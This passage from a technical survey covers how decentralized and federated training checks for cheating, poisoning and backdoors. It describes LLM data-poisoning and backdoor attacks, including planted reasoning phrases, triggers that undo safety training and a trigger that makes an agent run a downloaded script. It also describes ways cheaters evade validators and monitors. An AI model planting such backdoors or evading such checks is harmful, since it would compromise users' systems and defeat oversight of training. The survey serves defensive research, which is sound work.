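Even an intact chip can certify only which program ran, so its attestation doesn't show that the arithmetic was right. If a defective GPU miscalculates a gradient without reporting an error, the protected program will sign the faulty update like any other. Replaying the computation on a working machine would reveal the error, so a group that relies on attestation still needs occasional random audits.

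## Judging updates by their effects and statistics

Replay and cryptographic proofs check whether a participant carried out a prescribed computation. Lidin and colleagues decided against such checks for their open runs because a participant may improve on the prescribed computation, for instance by training on extra examples or finding a better step size. Their scoring system, Gauntlet, measures how much each update helps the model and lets participants choose their own methods.

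### Scoring an update by the loss

A validator takes the shared weights θ, a participant's update Δ and a random set D of training examples. It computes the loss L before and after applying the update:

LossScore(Δ, D) = L(θ, D) − L(θ − βΔ, D)

A positive score means that the update lowers the loss. The factor β is smaller than the step size for the shared model, because a single update is noisier than an average of many, and larger steps made the rankings inconsistent. The test takes only a few forward passes. It also avoids the main obstacle to replay in a run like Covenant-72B, because the validator does not need the participant's optimizer state or error-feedback buffer.

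In the three-participant example, suppose the validator's loss for the weight w is 5(w − 0.2)². At w = 0.50, the loss is 0.45. With β = 0.005, the honest slope of 4 moves the weight to 0.48 and lowers the loss to 0.392, for a score of 0.058. A reversed slope of −4 scores −0.062. The false slope of 13 scores 0.174, three times as much as the honest one, because it moves the weight in the right direction and the minimum is still far away. In the 1.2-billion-weight run, the validator reduced every value in an update to its sign before testing it, so 4 and 13 would have received the same score, and the test still would not have revealed that 13 was false.

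### Catching copies

All updates are publicly readable, so a participant could copy another's update and submit it before the round closes, or register several times and send the same update under each name. A copy would lower the loss as much as the original.

Gauntlet therefore checks whether participants trained on the examples assigned to them. The validator computes one LossScore on the assigned examples and another on random ones. Training usually helps most on the examples it used, so an honest update should do better on the assigned ones. A running average μ keeps track of the comparisons:

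new μ = γ · μ + (1 − γ) · sign(LossScore on assigned data − LossScore on random data)

where γ determines how slowly old results fade. A participant that ignores its assignment wins about half the comparisons, so its μ stays near zero. If honest participants won 70%, their μ would average 0.4. It would then take about 25 comparisons to tell the two apart with reasonable confidence, and a participant does not get one in every round.

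### Ranking participants over time

LossScores vary widely from round to round, even for a participant that always works the same way. Rankings within a round are more reliable. Gauntlet therefore feeds each round's ranking into OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games, and multiplies the resulting rating by μ:

PeerScore = μ · LossRating

Checks that need less computation cover more participants. The validator checks whether each update arrived on time and in the right format. It also compares the few weights that each participant reports with its own and divides the average difference by the step size, which gives roughly how many steps the participant's model has drifted. A drift of more than three steps counts as a failure. Each failed check multiplies μ by 0.75, so five failures cut it to 24% of its former value.

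The 1.2-billion-weight run lasted 20,000 rounds. In each round, the validator could run the loss test on 5 participants, while the 15 with the highest scores contributed equally to the average. At least ten of the 15 updates therefore entered the model based on their senders' earlier results. With 20 active participants, the validator would test each one every four rounds on average and would need about 100 rounds to make 25 comparisons for each.

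During the first half of the run, the loss fell faster than in a conventional run with the same number of participants and the standard amount of data. Lidin and colleagues take this as a sign that participants did more than the standard program required. In a simulation with three participants, the rating soon favoured the participant that processed twice as much data and penalised the one that had fallen three rounds behind.

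Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that a participant may do harm that the scores do not capture, and that one with a good record can send a single destructive update before its score falls. An extremely large update could dominate the average even if it counted only once. To prevent this, they scaled all updates to the same length before averaging and kept only the signs of the averaged values. In Covenant-72B, they scaled updates relative to their median length. Scaling limits the size of an update, but the sender still controls its direction.

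### SENTINEL's verifiers

Gauntlet's test does not apply to the activations that participants in a pipeline pass to one another. *Exploring the Robustness of Decentralized Training for Large Language Models* (2023) simulated a malicious stage that reversed the signs of its activations or sent random noise during the backward pass. Dolatabadi and colleagues explain that this line of work dealt with such attacks by having a second participant repeat every computation, which halves the speed of training. Their system, SENTINEL, instead compares each message with what participants on that stage normally send.

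All messages between stages pass through trusted verifiers. For each stage, the verifiers keep a moving average m of the activations:

new m = β · m + (1 − β) · (average of the stage's current activations)

They keep another for the slopes that travel backwards. β is 0.9 for activations and 0.8 for slopes in the main tests. Four measures describe how far a message lies from the moving average, including the mean absolute difference and the share of values with the opposite sign. For each measure, the verifier finds the quartiles q₁, q₂ and q₃ of recently accepted distances, and flags a message if

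|distance − q₂| ≥ k · (q₃ − q₁)

With quartiles of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 and the usual starting value of k = 1.5, the method accepts distances between 0.7 and 1.3. It then adjusts k to keep false alarms below a chosen rate, so the limits follow normal changes during training. Five violations lead to a ban, but 100 clean steps in a row remove one violation from a participant's count. A message that reaches 100 times the limit leads to an immediate ban.

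A verifier that flags a message alerts the verifiers of later stages, so that honest participants are not blamed for errors passed down to them. The later verifiers label any further anomalies in that batch "tainted by upstream" and do not count them as violations. During the backward pass, the verifiers replace the affected gradients with the stored average. This rule depends on the first verifier noticing the problem, so it does not help against small corruptions that exceed the limits only several stages later.

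### How well SENTINEL identifies attackers

Precision is the share of banned participants that were attackers, and recall is the share of attackers that were banned. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

The table shows a selection of results. The last column compares the final loss with that of a run without attackers.

| Weights | Participants | Attack | Precision | Recall | F1 | Rise in loss |
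|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 128 | Activations from 100 steps earlier | 88.9% | 100% | 94.1% | 0.020 |
| 0.6 billion | 128 | Slopes with reversed signs | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.072 |
| 0.6 billion | 128 | Mixed | 83.7% | 92.3% | 87.8% | 0.010 |
| 1.2 billion | 64 | Activations from 100 steps earlier | 37.5% | 100% | 54.5% | 0.051 |
| 1.2 billion | 64 | Noise added to activations | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.015 |
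| 4 billion | 176 | Mixed, activations only | 94.9% | 68.6% | 79.6% | 0.046 |

SENTINEL did well against many attacks that would otherwise have ruined the model. Without it, the old activations in the first row raised the final loss from about 3.8 to 7.7. SENTINEL also caught every attacker that imitated the verifiers' moving average and drifted slowly towards a target.

However, the false positives are substantial. In the mixed test with 128 participants, the percentages mean that 36 of 39 attackers and 7 honest participants were banned. In the 1.2-billion-weight test with old activations, they mean that all 40 participants in the five stages with attackers were banned, including 25 honest ones. Dolatabadi and colleagues had done little tuning for this model and say that it needs improvement.

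The SENTINEL paper also proves, under simplifying assumptions, that the damage from undetected attackers is limited in proportion to the detection threshold, but this damage can still matter. When attackers flipped the signs of a random 1% of the gradient values, SENTINEL caught none of them, and the final loss was 3.990 instead of 3.821. A model with the higher loss typically assigns about 16% less probability to the correct next token than one with the lower loss.

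These results depend on several favourable conditions. The verifiers are trustworthy, as are the participants on the first stage and the last two. Only honest participants take part in the first 1,000 of 5,000 steps, while the verifiers learn what is normal. Verifiers that started checking earlier flagged many honest participants. The operator could run the verifiers itself at modest cost, since they need no GPUs. Dolatabadi and colleagues estimate that each verifier costs about $0.15 per hour, compared with $1.21 for a participant's machine.

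Attackers must also be a minority on every stage. If more than half of a stage's participants look abnormal at once, the verifiers treat this as a change in the data and drop the flags. The main experiments placed exactly two attackers among the eight participants on each of 13 stages. If each participant instead had an independent one-in-four chance of being an attacker, there would be about a 79% chance that at least one stage lacked an honest majority. False positives also increased when more than 60% of the attackers acted at the same time.

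### Tracing losses through random routes

*Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to locate attackers in a pipeline without examining the activations. A coordinator sends each text along a random route, with one participant per stage, and records the route and the final loss. It then calculates the average loss of the texts that passed through each participant.

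They simulated five stages with five participants each. The normal loss was 4.5, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and an attacker on the route raised it by 10%. With a single attacker, the expected averages are:

| Participant | Expected average loss |
|---|---|
| The attacker | 4.95 |
| Others on the same stage | 4.50 |
| Participants on other stages | 4.59 |

Participants on other stages look slightly worse because a fifth of their texts pass through the attacker. With 100 texts each, random variation in these averages is only about 0.02 to 0.03, so the attacker stands out. An attacker that raised the loss by 0.1% would need to process about 18,000 texts before its average stood out by three standard errors.

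The method assumes that the recorded losses are genuine and that attackers on different stages do not coordinate. The simulation generated the losses from a formula instead of training a network. Quinque and colleagues left the method out of their first release, in which validators instead repeat part of a randomly chosen participant's work.

### Reinforcement learning with shared answers

After the main training, developers often use reinforcement learning to improve a model's reasoning. In GRPO, a common method, the model answers each question several times. A program gives each answer a reward r, typically 1 if the format and final result are correct and 0 otherwise. The answer's advantage is

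A = (r − average reward for the question) / (standard deviation of those rewards)

If an answer has a positive advantage, training makes every token in it more likely. Participants can divide the work by generating answers separately and sharing them, which takes far less bandwidth than sharing gradients.

Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) showed in *Hail to the Thief* that participants can poison one another's models this way. If two of four answers are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1. That advantage applies to every token in the answer, so training reinforces a phrase planted in the reasoning as much as the calculation that led to the result.

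In the main tests, one of four participants was malicious and the models had 1.5 billion weights. Within about 40 rounds of training, nearly all the honest models' answers contained a planted phrase. An attack that taught a false equation succeeded about 90% of the time, and one that inserted an unwanted software library into program code succeeded over 50% of the time. A fourth attack more than doubled the length of the answers.

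Blagoev and colleagues tested two defences. The first works when all participants have the same model. Each participant runs the received answers through its own copy and checks that every token is among the 50 most likely at its position. This stopped the planted phrase and the software library but not the false equation, because the wrong number was already a plausible continuation under the model.

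The second defence uses a separate language model as a judge. It also stopped the phrase and the library, and the honest models unlearned the false equation after about 50 rounds. In a separate test, however, the judge rejected a quarter of the correct, harmless solutions. When it gave its verdict without reasoning first, it rejected only 5% of them but accepted 86% of the answers with the planted phrase.

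Neither defence stopped the attack that made answers longer. The attacker had the shared model answer each question 80 times and submitted the longest correct answer, so every submission was genuine. A length limit would reduce the harm but could exclude useful long answers. Blagoev and colleagues suggest combining reproducible arithmetic with public random seeds, so that others can regenerate an answer exactly. If the protocol also assigned the seeds, the attacker could not choose from 80 attempts.

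### Checking which model produced an answer

Templar Research's *grail-v0* describes a working system in which participants generate answers and a central trainer updates the model. To save money, a participant might use a smaller model than agreed. The system checks for this using the model's hidden state, a list of thousands of intermediate values at each token. The participant takes the 32 largest values, rounds them coarsely to absorb differences between GPUs, and combines them with random multipliers into a four-byte sketch.

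A validator runs the same text through its own copy of the model and compares the sketches at 16 positions. At each position, it accepts at most 201 of 121,921 possible values, or 0.16%. Assuming all values are equally likely, Templar Research calculates that guessing all 16 is practically impossible. Guesses near zero would succeed more often, because sums of random terms cluster there, but not often enough to matter.

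Some cheaters evaded the sketches by writing the answer with a smaller model and then running the finished text through the agreed one to obtain the right hidden states. Others altered the first few tokens to give away the solution. The validator therefore also checks the probabilities that the agreed model assigns to the submitted tokens. Text from another model tends to contain more unlikely tokens, which lowers the tenth percentile of these probabilities.

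The penalties depend on how reliable each check is. A wrong sketch leads to an immediate ban of about two hours, because honest participants almost never fail this test. Unusual token probabilities sometimes occur in honest answers, so they lead to a ban only if they appear in a large share of a participant's answers. Validation takes place in the six-minute window after the answers were generated, when the trainer is already using them, so a cheater can influence one window of training before being caught.

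*DiFR* (2025) checks the tokens more directly by having the provider of a language model and the checker use the same random seed, which leaves the provider little freedom in choosing tokens. With 300 tokens, the method could distinguish a model compressed to 4-bit numbers from the original almost perfectly. It was designed for services that run finished models, but it would also suit participants who generate answers for training.

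### Backdoors that leave the average loss unchanged

Suppose a backdoor's trigger occurs in a share p of all texts. Then

average loss = (1 − p) · (loss on normal texts) + p · (loss on texts with the trigger)

If the trigger appears in one text in a million and the backdoor raises the loss on such texts by 5, the average loss rises by only 0.000005. A validator that tests 1,000 random texts has a 0.1% chance of including one with the trigger. A participant that trains properly on its assigned examples and adds a small backdoor can therefore get a good LossScore. It can also pass the comparison with random data, because it did the assigned work.

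Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, demonstrated a backdoor attack in a pipeline. The attacker controlled one of four stages while the group fine-tuned a model with one billion weights on financial conversations. The validation loss hardly changed, but when harmful requests contained the trigger, the share of safe responses fell from 80% to 6%. The backdoor still worked on about 60% of such requests after further safety training. Ersoy and colleagues did not test the attack against SENTINEL, whose designers list backdoors among the threats it does not address.

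### Statistical suspicion and proof

Anyone can verify a low LossScore by repeating the test if the update, the weights and the test examples are public. However, the score does not show why the update was bad. The sender may be an attacker, or may have had a defective GPU, old weights or an unlucky batch. Similarly, others can confirm that a message flagged by SENTINEL was unusual, but an unusual message may be correct.

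Even a seemingly accurate check can flag more honest participants than attackers when attackers are rare. Suppose a check flags 90% of attackers and 1% of honest participants. In a run with 10 attackers among 1,000 participants, it would flag 9 attackers and about 10 honest participants. Such a check would be a poor basis for a permanent ban or a public accusation, but it may be good enough for deciding whose updates to leave out of a round. Covenant-72B aimed to have slightly more participants than it needed, so that others could replace anyone it excluded.

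The group can also use a flag to decide where to look for proof. In SENTINEL's setting, the verifier has the input to the suspicious computation, and other participants on the same stage have the same weights. One of them could repeat the computation, and if the arithmetic is reproducible, a different result would prove a fault. This check is not possible in Gauntlet, because participants choose their own methods and there is no prescribed result to compare with. A group could preserve some of that freedom by having participants commit to their examples and settings before each round. An auditor could then check whether an update matches what its sender declared, even if all participants train differently.

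## Harmful data processed honestly

In the three-participant example, suppose C changes the labels in its batch so that the correct slope for that batch is 13 instead of 4. C then runs the agreed program, sends 13, and logs hashes of the batch and the starting weights. An auditor who repeats the computation on the same batch also gets 13. A cryptographic proof or trusted hardware would confirm that C computed its slope correctly. The batch is an outside input, like the false sensor readings that PeerReview cannot detect.

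Methods that look for inconsistent behaviour also have trouble with this case. FLDetector flags participants whose updates do not fit their earlier ones, but someone who follows the training algorithm on poisoned data produces no such inconsistency, as Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*. In their CIFAR-10 test with such attackers, FLDetector missed 85% of them and wrongly flagged 54% of the honest participants, although it did well on handwritten digits.

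### How little poison is enough

Earlier research usually measured a poisoning attack by the share of training data that was poisoned. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested whether an attack's success depends on that share or on the absolute number of poisoned documents. They trained models with 0.6, 2, 7 and 13 billion weights from scratch on about 20 tokens per weight, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through the data. For the two smaller sizes, they also trained models with half and twice as much clean text. They used three random seeds per setting, for a total of 72 models.

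Each poisoned document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and 400 to 900 random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The researchers measured perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

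In Covenant-72B, each participant processed 5,760 sequences per round, so 250 documents of this length would make up about 4% of one participant's data for a round. One round might not be enough, however, because Souly and colleagues spread the poison over all of training, and a second backdoor they tested faded slowly when training continued on clean text. A participant could instead add one document per round for 250 rounds, but Souly and colleagues did not test training with local steps and compressed updates.

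Gibberish is also a simple behaviour to teach, and the study did not check whether the backdoor survives later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this for a more dangerous behaviour. The poisoned documents read like ordinary technical writing and stated that file paths containing a certain company's name call for a command that downloads and runs a script. They made up 0.1% of 100 billion training tokens. After three further stages of training on clean data, a model with four billion weights issued the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of the test requests that contained such a path. The figure was 51.9% for a model with 1.7 billion weights and 13.1% for one with 0.6 billion.

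That attack took about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents and a rare string of characters as the trigger, the success rate was 1.4% in a single run, compared with 20% for the same trigger with the full number of documents. A few hundred documents can plant a simple backdoor, but the evidence does not show that they are enough for a complex one that must survive later training.

### Assigned, committed and private data

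Whether a participant can poison its own batch depends on who chooses the data and what the participant has to publish beforehand.

| Training data | Can a participant use its own poison and pass replay? | What the group can examine later |
|---|---|---|
| Public, assigned by a shared seed | No | The exact examples |
| Private, with a hash published before training | Yes | The original examples, if the participant discloses them |
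| Private, without a published hash | Yes | Whatever the participant chooses to show |

When participants must train on assigned public data, no participant can exploit this gap, because C could pass replay only by submitting the slope for the original labels. The gap returns if participants may add their own examples, as they could in the 1.2-billion-weight run scored by Gauntlet.

Outsiders can still poison the public dataset before the run begins. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that a comment planted on a web page has a 0.13% chance of reaching a finished training dataset. At that rate, placing 250 documents would take comments on about 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated posting. A participant whose seed selects such a page has done nothing wrong, and replay will correctly find no fault. The harmful data can be traced to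 the web page, and perhaps to the comment's author, only if the dataset records where its documents came from, because the training log doesn't otherwise include either.

For private data, the participant can arrange its examples in a Merkle tree and publish the root before the first round. A public draw then selects positions in the tree for each batch, and an audit or a zero-knowledge proof can show that the update was computed from the committed examples. The commitment prevents the participant from later swapping those examples for clean ones, but it does not show that they are harmless. If a hospital is legally barred from showing patient records to the group, the commitment helps only if both sides accept an independent examiner.

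The group might instead test each committed dataset before accepting it, for example by training a small model on it alone. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that such a test can miss the poison. The researchers told a language model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, a copy fine-tuned on the combined lists answered in German to 72% of test prompts that mentioned Michael, and to none of the others.

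The proposed explanation is that the number task and the name always occur together in the poisoned data, so training links the German answers to the task and not to the name. The clean lists provide the contrast that ties the behaviour to the name. In a shared run, honest participants could provide that contrast. The effect also occurred with a harmful trait. Mixing in clean examples raised the rate of misaligned answers under a particular system prompt from 6.7% to 15.7%.

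### CalTrain's fingerprints

If nobody can recognise the poison in advance, the group can keep records that allow it to work backwards once the model misbehaves. CalTrain, which Gu, Jamjoom and colleagues (2018) describe in *Reaching Data Confidentiality and Model Accountability on the CalTrain*, was an early system of this kind. Participants send their encrypted data to a server, which decrypts it only inside a trusted execution environment. After training, the system records four items for every example:

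- a fingerprint, which consists of the values that the example produces in the network's second-to-last layer
- the label
- the participant that supplied the example
- a hash of the example

When a user finds a wrong prediction, the system computes the fingerprint of the misclassified input and looks for the training examples with the same label and the closest fingerprints. The participants who supplied those examples must hand them over, and the hashes show whether they are the originals. Protected training took 6% to 22% longer than normal, depending on how many layers ran inside the protected area.

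Gu and colleagues tested the search on a face-recognition model with a backdoor that made it identify anyone as the actor A.J. Buckley if a small stamp appeared in the picture. For a stamped picture of the director Ridley Scott, the nine closest training examples were all poisoned. For a stamped picture of the actress Eleanor Tomlinson, three of the nine were ordinary labelling mistakes. In the public dataset behind the model, at least 24% of the pictures labelled as Buckley showed someone else. A participant that had supplied these mislabelled pictures in good faith would have come under suspicion along with the attacker.

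The paper details only three such searches, too few to estimate an error rate. CalTrain also requires all the data to be on one server, so it does not suit federated learning.

### FLForensics

The method of Jia and colleagues, called FLForensics, needs only the updates. During training, the server saves the shared weights and every participant's update in some of the rounds. Later, someone reports an input x to which the model gives a wrong label y. The server then estimates how much each participant i contributed to this answer:

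sᵢ = − Σₜ αₜ · ⟨∇ℓ(x, y; wₜ), gᵢₜ⟩

The sum covers the saved rounds t. wₜ stands for the shared weights, αₜ for the step size, and gᵢₜ for the participant's local weights minus the shared ones. The gradient ∇ℓ is the rate at which the loss for answering y to x changes with each weight. A high score means the participant's updates pushed the model towards the wrong answer.

Honest participants with many examples of label y also get high scores, because their updates make the model more likely to predict y for any input. The server therefore computes a second score, s′, for another input x′ that it also labels y. This input can be random noise. An attacker's updates should affect the model's prediction for x much more than its prediction for x′.

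Suppose the model has two weights and the server saved one round with a step size of 1. The gradient is (−2, −1) for x and (0, −2) for x′.

| Participant | Change to the weights | s | s′ | s′/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, honest, few examples of y | (0, −0.1) | −0.1 | −0.2 | Not needed |
| B, honest, many examples of y | (0.1, 0.6) | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| C, attacker | (0.5, 0) | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

With many participants, the server first rescales both scores to the same range and groups similar participants with HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that does not need the number of groups in advance. It clears every group whose average s is not positive, which removes A in this example. It then divides the total s′ of the remaining groups by their total s, which gives 1.2/1.8, or 0.67, and flags any group whose own ratio is at or below that value. C's ratio is 0 and B's is 1.5, so it flags only C.

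### What the theorem assumes

Jia and colleagues proved that an attacker's s is at least as high as that of any honest participant with few examples of y, and that its gap s′ − s is no larger than any honest participant's. They assumed that all participants take part in every saved round, that x′ is a genuine input with label y, and that the loss is linear near the current weights.

The theorem also assumes that in every saved round, an attacker's update would by itself leave the loss on x no higher than an honest update would, and that an honest update would leave the loss on x′ no higher than an attacker's would. When the loss is linear, the scores follow directly from these differences in loss, so the assumption contains most of the conclusion. The theorem does not cover an attacker who behaves honestly in some of the saved rounds, and it does not guarantee that the clustering will separate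 attackers from honest participants.

### Error rates on five datasets

The experiments are therefore more informative than the theorem. They had 100 participants, including 20 attackers, except on ImageNet-Fruits, which had 40 participants, including 8 attackers. In the first attack, the attackers added images or texts with a trigger and a wrong label to their data, then trained normally. In the edge-case attack, they added unusual examples with a wrong label but no trigger. Replay would not detect either attack. It would detect the third, "A Little Is Enough", which uses invented updates. In each table cell, the first number is the share of honest participants accused and the second is the share of attackers missed.

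| Dataset | Trigger | Edge cases | A Little Is Enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 0% / 0% | 0% / 10% | 0% / 0% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Sentiment140 (tweets) | 2.5% / 0% | 3.8% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| ImageNet-Fruits (photographs) | 0% / 0% | 3.1% / 12.5% | 0% / 0% |

These are very good results, since the method accused at most three honest participants and missed at most two attackers on any dataset. Saving about every tenth round took 3 to 22 GB of storage for these small models. The method also worked when the server used the median or trimmed mean, which had often failed to stop the attacks.

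FLForensics does less well against weak attacks. When each attacker used its poisoned data in only a fifth of the rounds, chosen at random, the backdoor worked on 20% of triggered images and FLForensics missed 35% of the attackers. Jia and colleagues see this as a dilemma for attackers, who can avoid being caught only by making the attack less effective. But a backdoor that works one time in five may be enough if it runs a malicious command on someone's computer.

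An input unrelated to a successful backdoor can lead to false accusations. The threshold is an average of the groups' ratios, so at least one group with a positive score is always at or below it, even if every participant is honest. In a test with a trigger too small to work, the method accused 10 of the 80 honest participants and none of the 20 attackers. A preliminary check that compares the two scores within each group can reduce this risk. It correctly recognised 48 of 50 backdoor inputs and 49 of 50 ordinary errors. The paper leaves open whether an attacker could frame someone by reporting a specially constructed input.

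Somebody also has to notice the harm and report an example of it, because the server can't compute a score without an input that triggers it. *ToxScreen* (2026), a collection of about 800 language models with backdoors, shows why this may take a long time. The models have 1 to 70 billion weights, and the backdoors hardly affected their performance on normal tasks.

### Tracing harm in language models

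The same score could in principle work for a language model, with a prompt as x and the harmful response as y. It mainly requires stored updates, which a run like Covenant-72B already has. If the prompt and response total 1,000 tokens and the comparison text is equally long, computing both gradients for all 6,190 rounds would take about as much computation as one participant's work in a single round. This excludes rebuilding the weights from the stored updates. Jia and colleagues tested nothing larger than a standard image classifier, so their error rates may not carry over. *ProToken* (2026), which aims to trace a federated language model's responses to participants, raises the further difficulty that a response may come from what the model learned before the participants started training it.

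Other methods search the training data. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) presents CodeTracer, which starts from insecure code that a programming assistant has written. A separate language model summarises what makes the code dangerous, a search finds the 500 most similar training files, and the language model checks whether each contains the same flaw. This took at most 47 seconds and cost $0.33 per case. In the main tests, which used 80,000 clean files and usually 20 poisoned ones, CodeTracer never missed more than 3% of the poisoned files.

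However, in one of these tests CodeTracer also flagged 40 clean files, about two thirds of all the files it flagged. It identifies only files, so a group would need a record like CalTrain's to find out who supplied them. The group would then have to examine each flagged file before accusing anyone. Gao and colleagues also recommend that a person review the reports, since an attacker could invent one.

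Searching the training data for examples similar to the harmful output fails if the poisoned data does not resemble that output. The number lists in the experiment by Clarke and colleagues, for example, contained no German. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) poisoned less than 0.005% of the tokens to teach models secret responses to secret prompts, although neither the prompts nor the responses appeared in the training data. A score based on updates does not depend on this resemblance, which is a reason to keep the updates even when the data is public.

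The harm may also have more than one source. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, poisoned two successive stages of turning a raw model into an assistant. The model learned from example answers in the first stage and from people's preferences between answers in the second. When only the first dataset was poisoned, clean training in the second stage reduced the backdoor's success to nearly zero. Poisoning 5% of the preferences alone also had little effect, but combining the two produced a working backdoor. If different participants had supplied the two datasets, testing each dataset separately would have cleared both suppliers.

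### Undetectable backdoors

Tracing starts from an observed harm, but a careful group would prefer to find the backdoor before anyone uses it. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that detecting it in advance can be impossible when a dishonest company trains a model for a client.

In one construction, the company adds a hidden check for a digital signature to a finished model. Anyone with the secret key can alter an input slightly so that it carries a valid signature and changes the model's answer. Others cannot find an input on which the altered model differs from the original. Replaying the training would expose this backdoor, because honest training would not produce the added check.

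The other construction is a greater problem for a system with logs. It applies to a simple type of model that transforms its input with random numbers and then learns from the result. The company draws these numbers from a distribution with a hidden pattern but otherwise trains correctly on the prescribed data. No efficient test can distinguish the result from an honest model, even given the weights, the training data and the random numbers. An auditor who repeats the training with the logged random numbers will reproduce the model exactly.

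A log must therefore establish both what the random numbers were and where they came from. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the verifier supply them, that the trainer prove it drew them correctly, or that several servers draw them jointly, with at least one server honest. BTARD's joint draw meets the last condition, and a group could use it for the initial weights as well as the batches. Recording only a short seed for an agreed generator is weaker, because a participant could try many seeds and keep the most useful one.

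The proof covers two simple types of model and does not show that someone can hide a backdoor this well in a large language model. It also does not apply to poisoned data, since the company uses the data it was given. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that a backdoor installed only through the labels of poisoned examples cannot keep its trigger secret in the same way. If training on those examples teaches the model to recognise the trigger, anyone with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn to recognise it too. This helps a defender reconstruct a trigger but not discover that a backdoor exists, and the defender still has to obtain the examples. An attacker's committed dataset would contain them, but the group must first know whose dataset to open.

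## Attribution when individual updates are kept secret

FLForensics can trace a backdoor only if the server has stored every participant's updates. Many federated systems are designed to prevent this. The server can recover only the sum of the updates, because an individual update can reveal the records used to compute it.

Suppose a hospital's model predicts the length of a patient's stay in days from age x₁ and blood pressure x₂:

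p = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

If y is the actual stay and the loss is (p − y)²/2, the slopes for w₁, w₂ and b are

(p − y) · x₁, (p − y) · x₂ and (p − y)

For a 60-year-old with a blood pressure of 140 whose predicted stay is two days too long, the hospital sends 120, 280 and 2. Dividing the first two numbers by the third gives 60 and 140. The server also knows the weights, so it can compute the predicted stay and subtract 2 to get the actual stay. Larger batches and deeper networks mix the records together and make reconstruction harder, but Mishra, Abidin and Preneel (2026) note in *VeilFL* that it remains possible in some settings.

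### Masks that cancel

Secure aggregation hides each update by combining it with random numbers that cancel out when the updates are summed. In the three-participant example, A, B and C have slopes of 2, 3 and 4. Each pair agrees on a secret random number: 50 for A and B, 20 for A and C, and 65 for B and C. One member of the pair adds the number to its slope and the other subtracts it. Results wrap around at 100, so C's result of −81 becomes 19.

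| Participant | Slope | Masks | Message to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | + 50 + 20 | 72 |
| B | 3 | − 50 + 65 | 18 |
| C | 4 | − 20 − 65 | 19 |

The messages add up to 109, which wraps around to 9, and a third of that is 3, the correct average. To someone who doesn't know the masks, C's message of 19 is equally compatible with every slope from 0 to 99.

If C loses its connection before sending its message, the masks it shares with A and B stay in the sum, so the protocol needs a way to remove them. A design with two servers avoids this. C splits its 4 into two random-looking shares, such as 61 and 43, and sends one to each server. Each server adds up the shares it receives, and adding the two totals gives the sum of the slopes. The servers can leave out a participant by ignoring its shares, but they can also reconstruct every update if they collude.

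### What an auditor loses

If C sends a false slope of 13, its message is 28 and the sum is 18. A log signed by C can prove that C sent 28, but not that the 28 hid a slope of 13. The server can't measure how C's update changes the loss, compare it with other updates or calculate its FLForensics score. Outsiders already couldn't replay C's computation because they lack its data, and now they also lack the result they would check a replay against. Giskard can still compute a median of hidden updates, but it doesn't reveal whose values were far from that median.

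A and B could reveal C's update by disclosing the masks they share with C. This would also compromise the privacy of C's patients, whether or not C's update was faulty.

Secrecy hinders some attackers. The mimics in the bucketing experiments copied an honest participant's update, which a participant that sees only sums cannot do. The attack in "A Little Is Enough" still works, because its colluders do not need to see anyone else's update.

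One compromise is to reveal sums over smaller groups. *FedGT* (2023) uses overlapping groups and works out from their combined updates which participants are probably malicious. To see how this can work, arrange nine participants in a square:

A B C

D E F

G H I

The server learns the sum for each row and each column. If only the sums for D, E, F and for B, E, H look wrong, the likely culprit is E. If A and E are both attackers, the first two rows and the first two columns look wrong, so B and D also come under suspicion. These sums give less privacy than a single total, because each combines three updates instead of nine. Smaller or more numerous groups can remove that privacy completely. For example, the sums for A and B, A and C, and B and C are enough to calculate all three slopes. *FedGT* identified malicious participants in tests on three image datasets, but a suspicious sum is statistical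 evidence rather than proof.

### Proofs about hidden updates

A participant can also prove in zero knowledge that its hidden update obeys a rule, usually a limit on the update's length. If the limit in the example is 5, C cannot get a 13 accepted, but it can still send a 5, which moves the average from 3 to 3.33.

Rizzini, Esposito and colleagues (2026) describe one such system, ACORN, in their survey *SoK: Verifiable Integrity Claims for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*. Each participant proves that it masked its update correctly, that every value lies within a set range, and that the update meets further limits, such as one on its length. For ResNet-20, an image classifier with about 270,000 weights, producing the proofs for one update took 76 seconds on a laptop processor, and checking them took 0.29 seconds. Proving time grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights, so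 a model with a billion weights would take more than three days per update on the same processor.

PINE, a protocol for two servers, checks that

x₁² + x₂² + … + x_d² ≤ B

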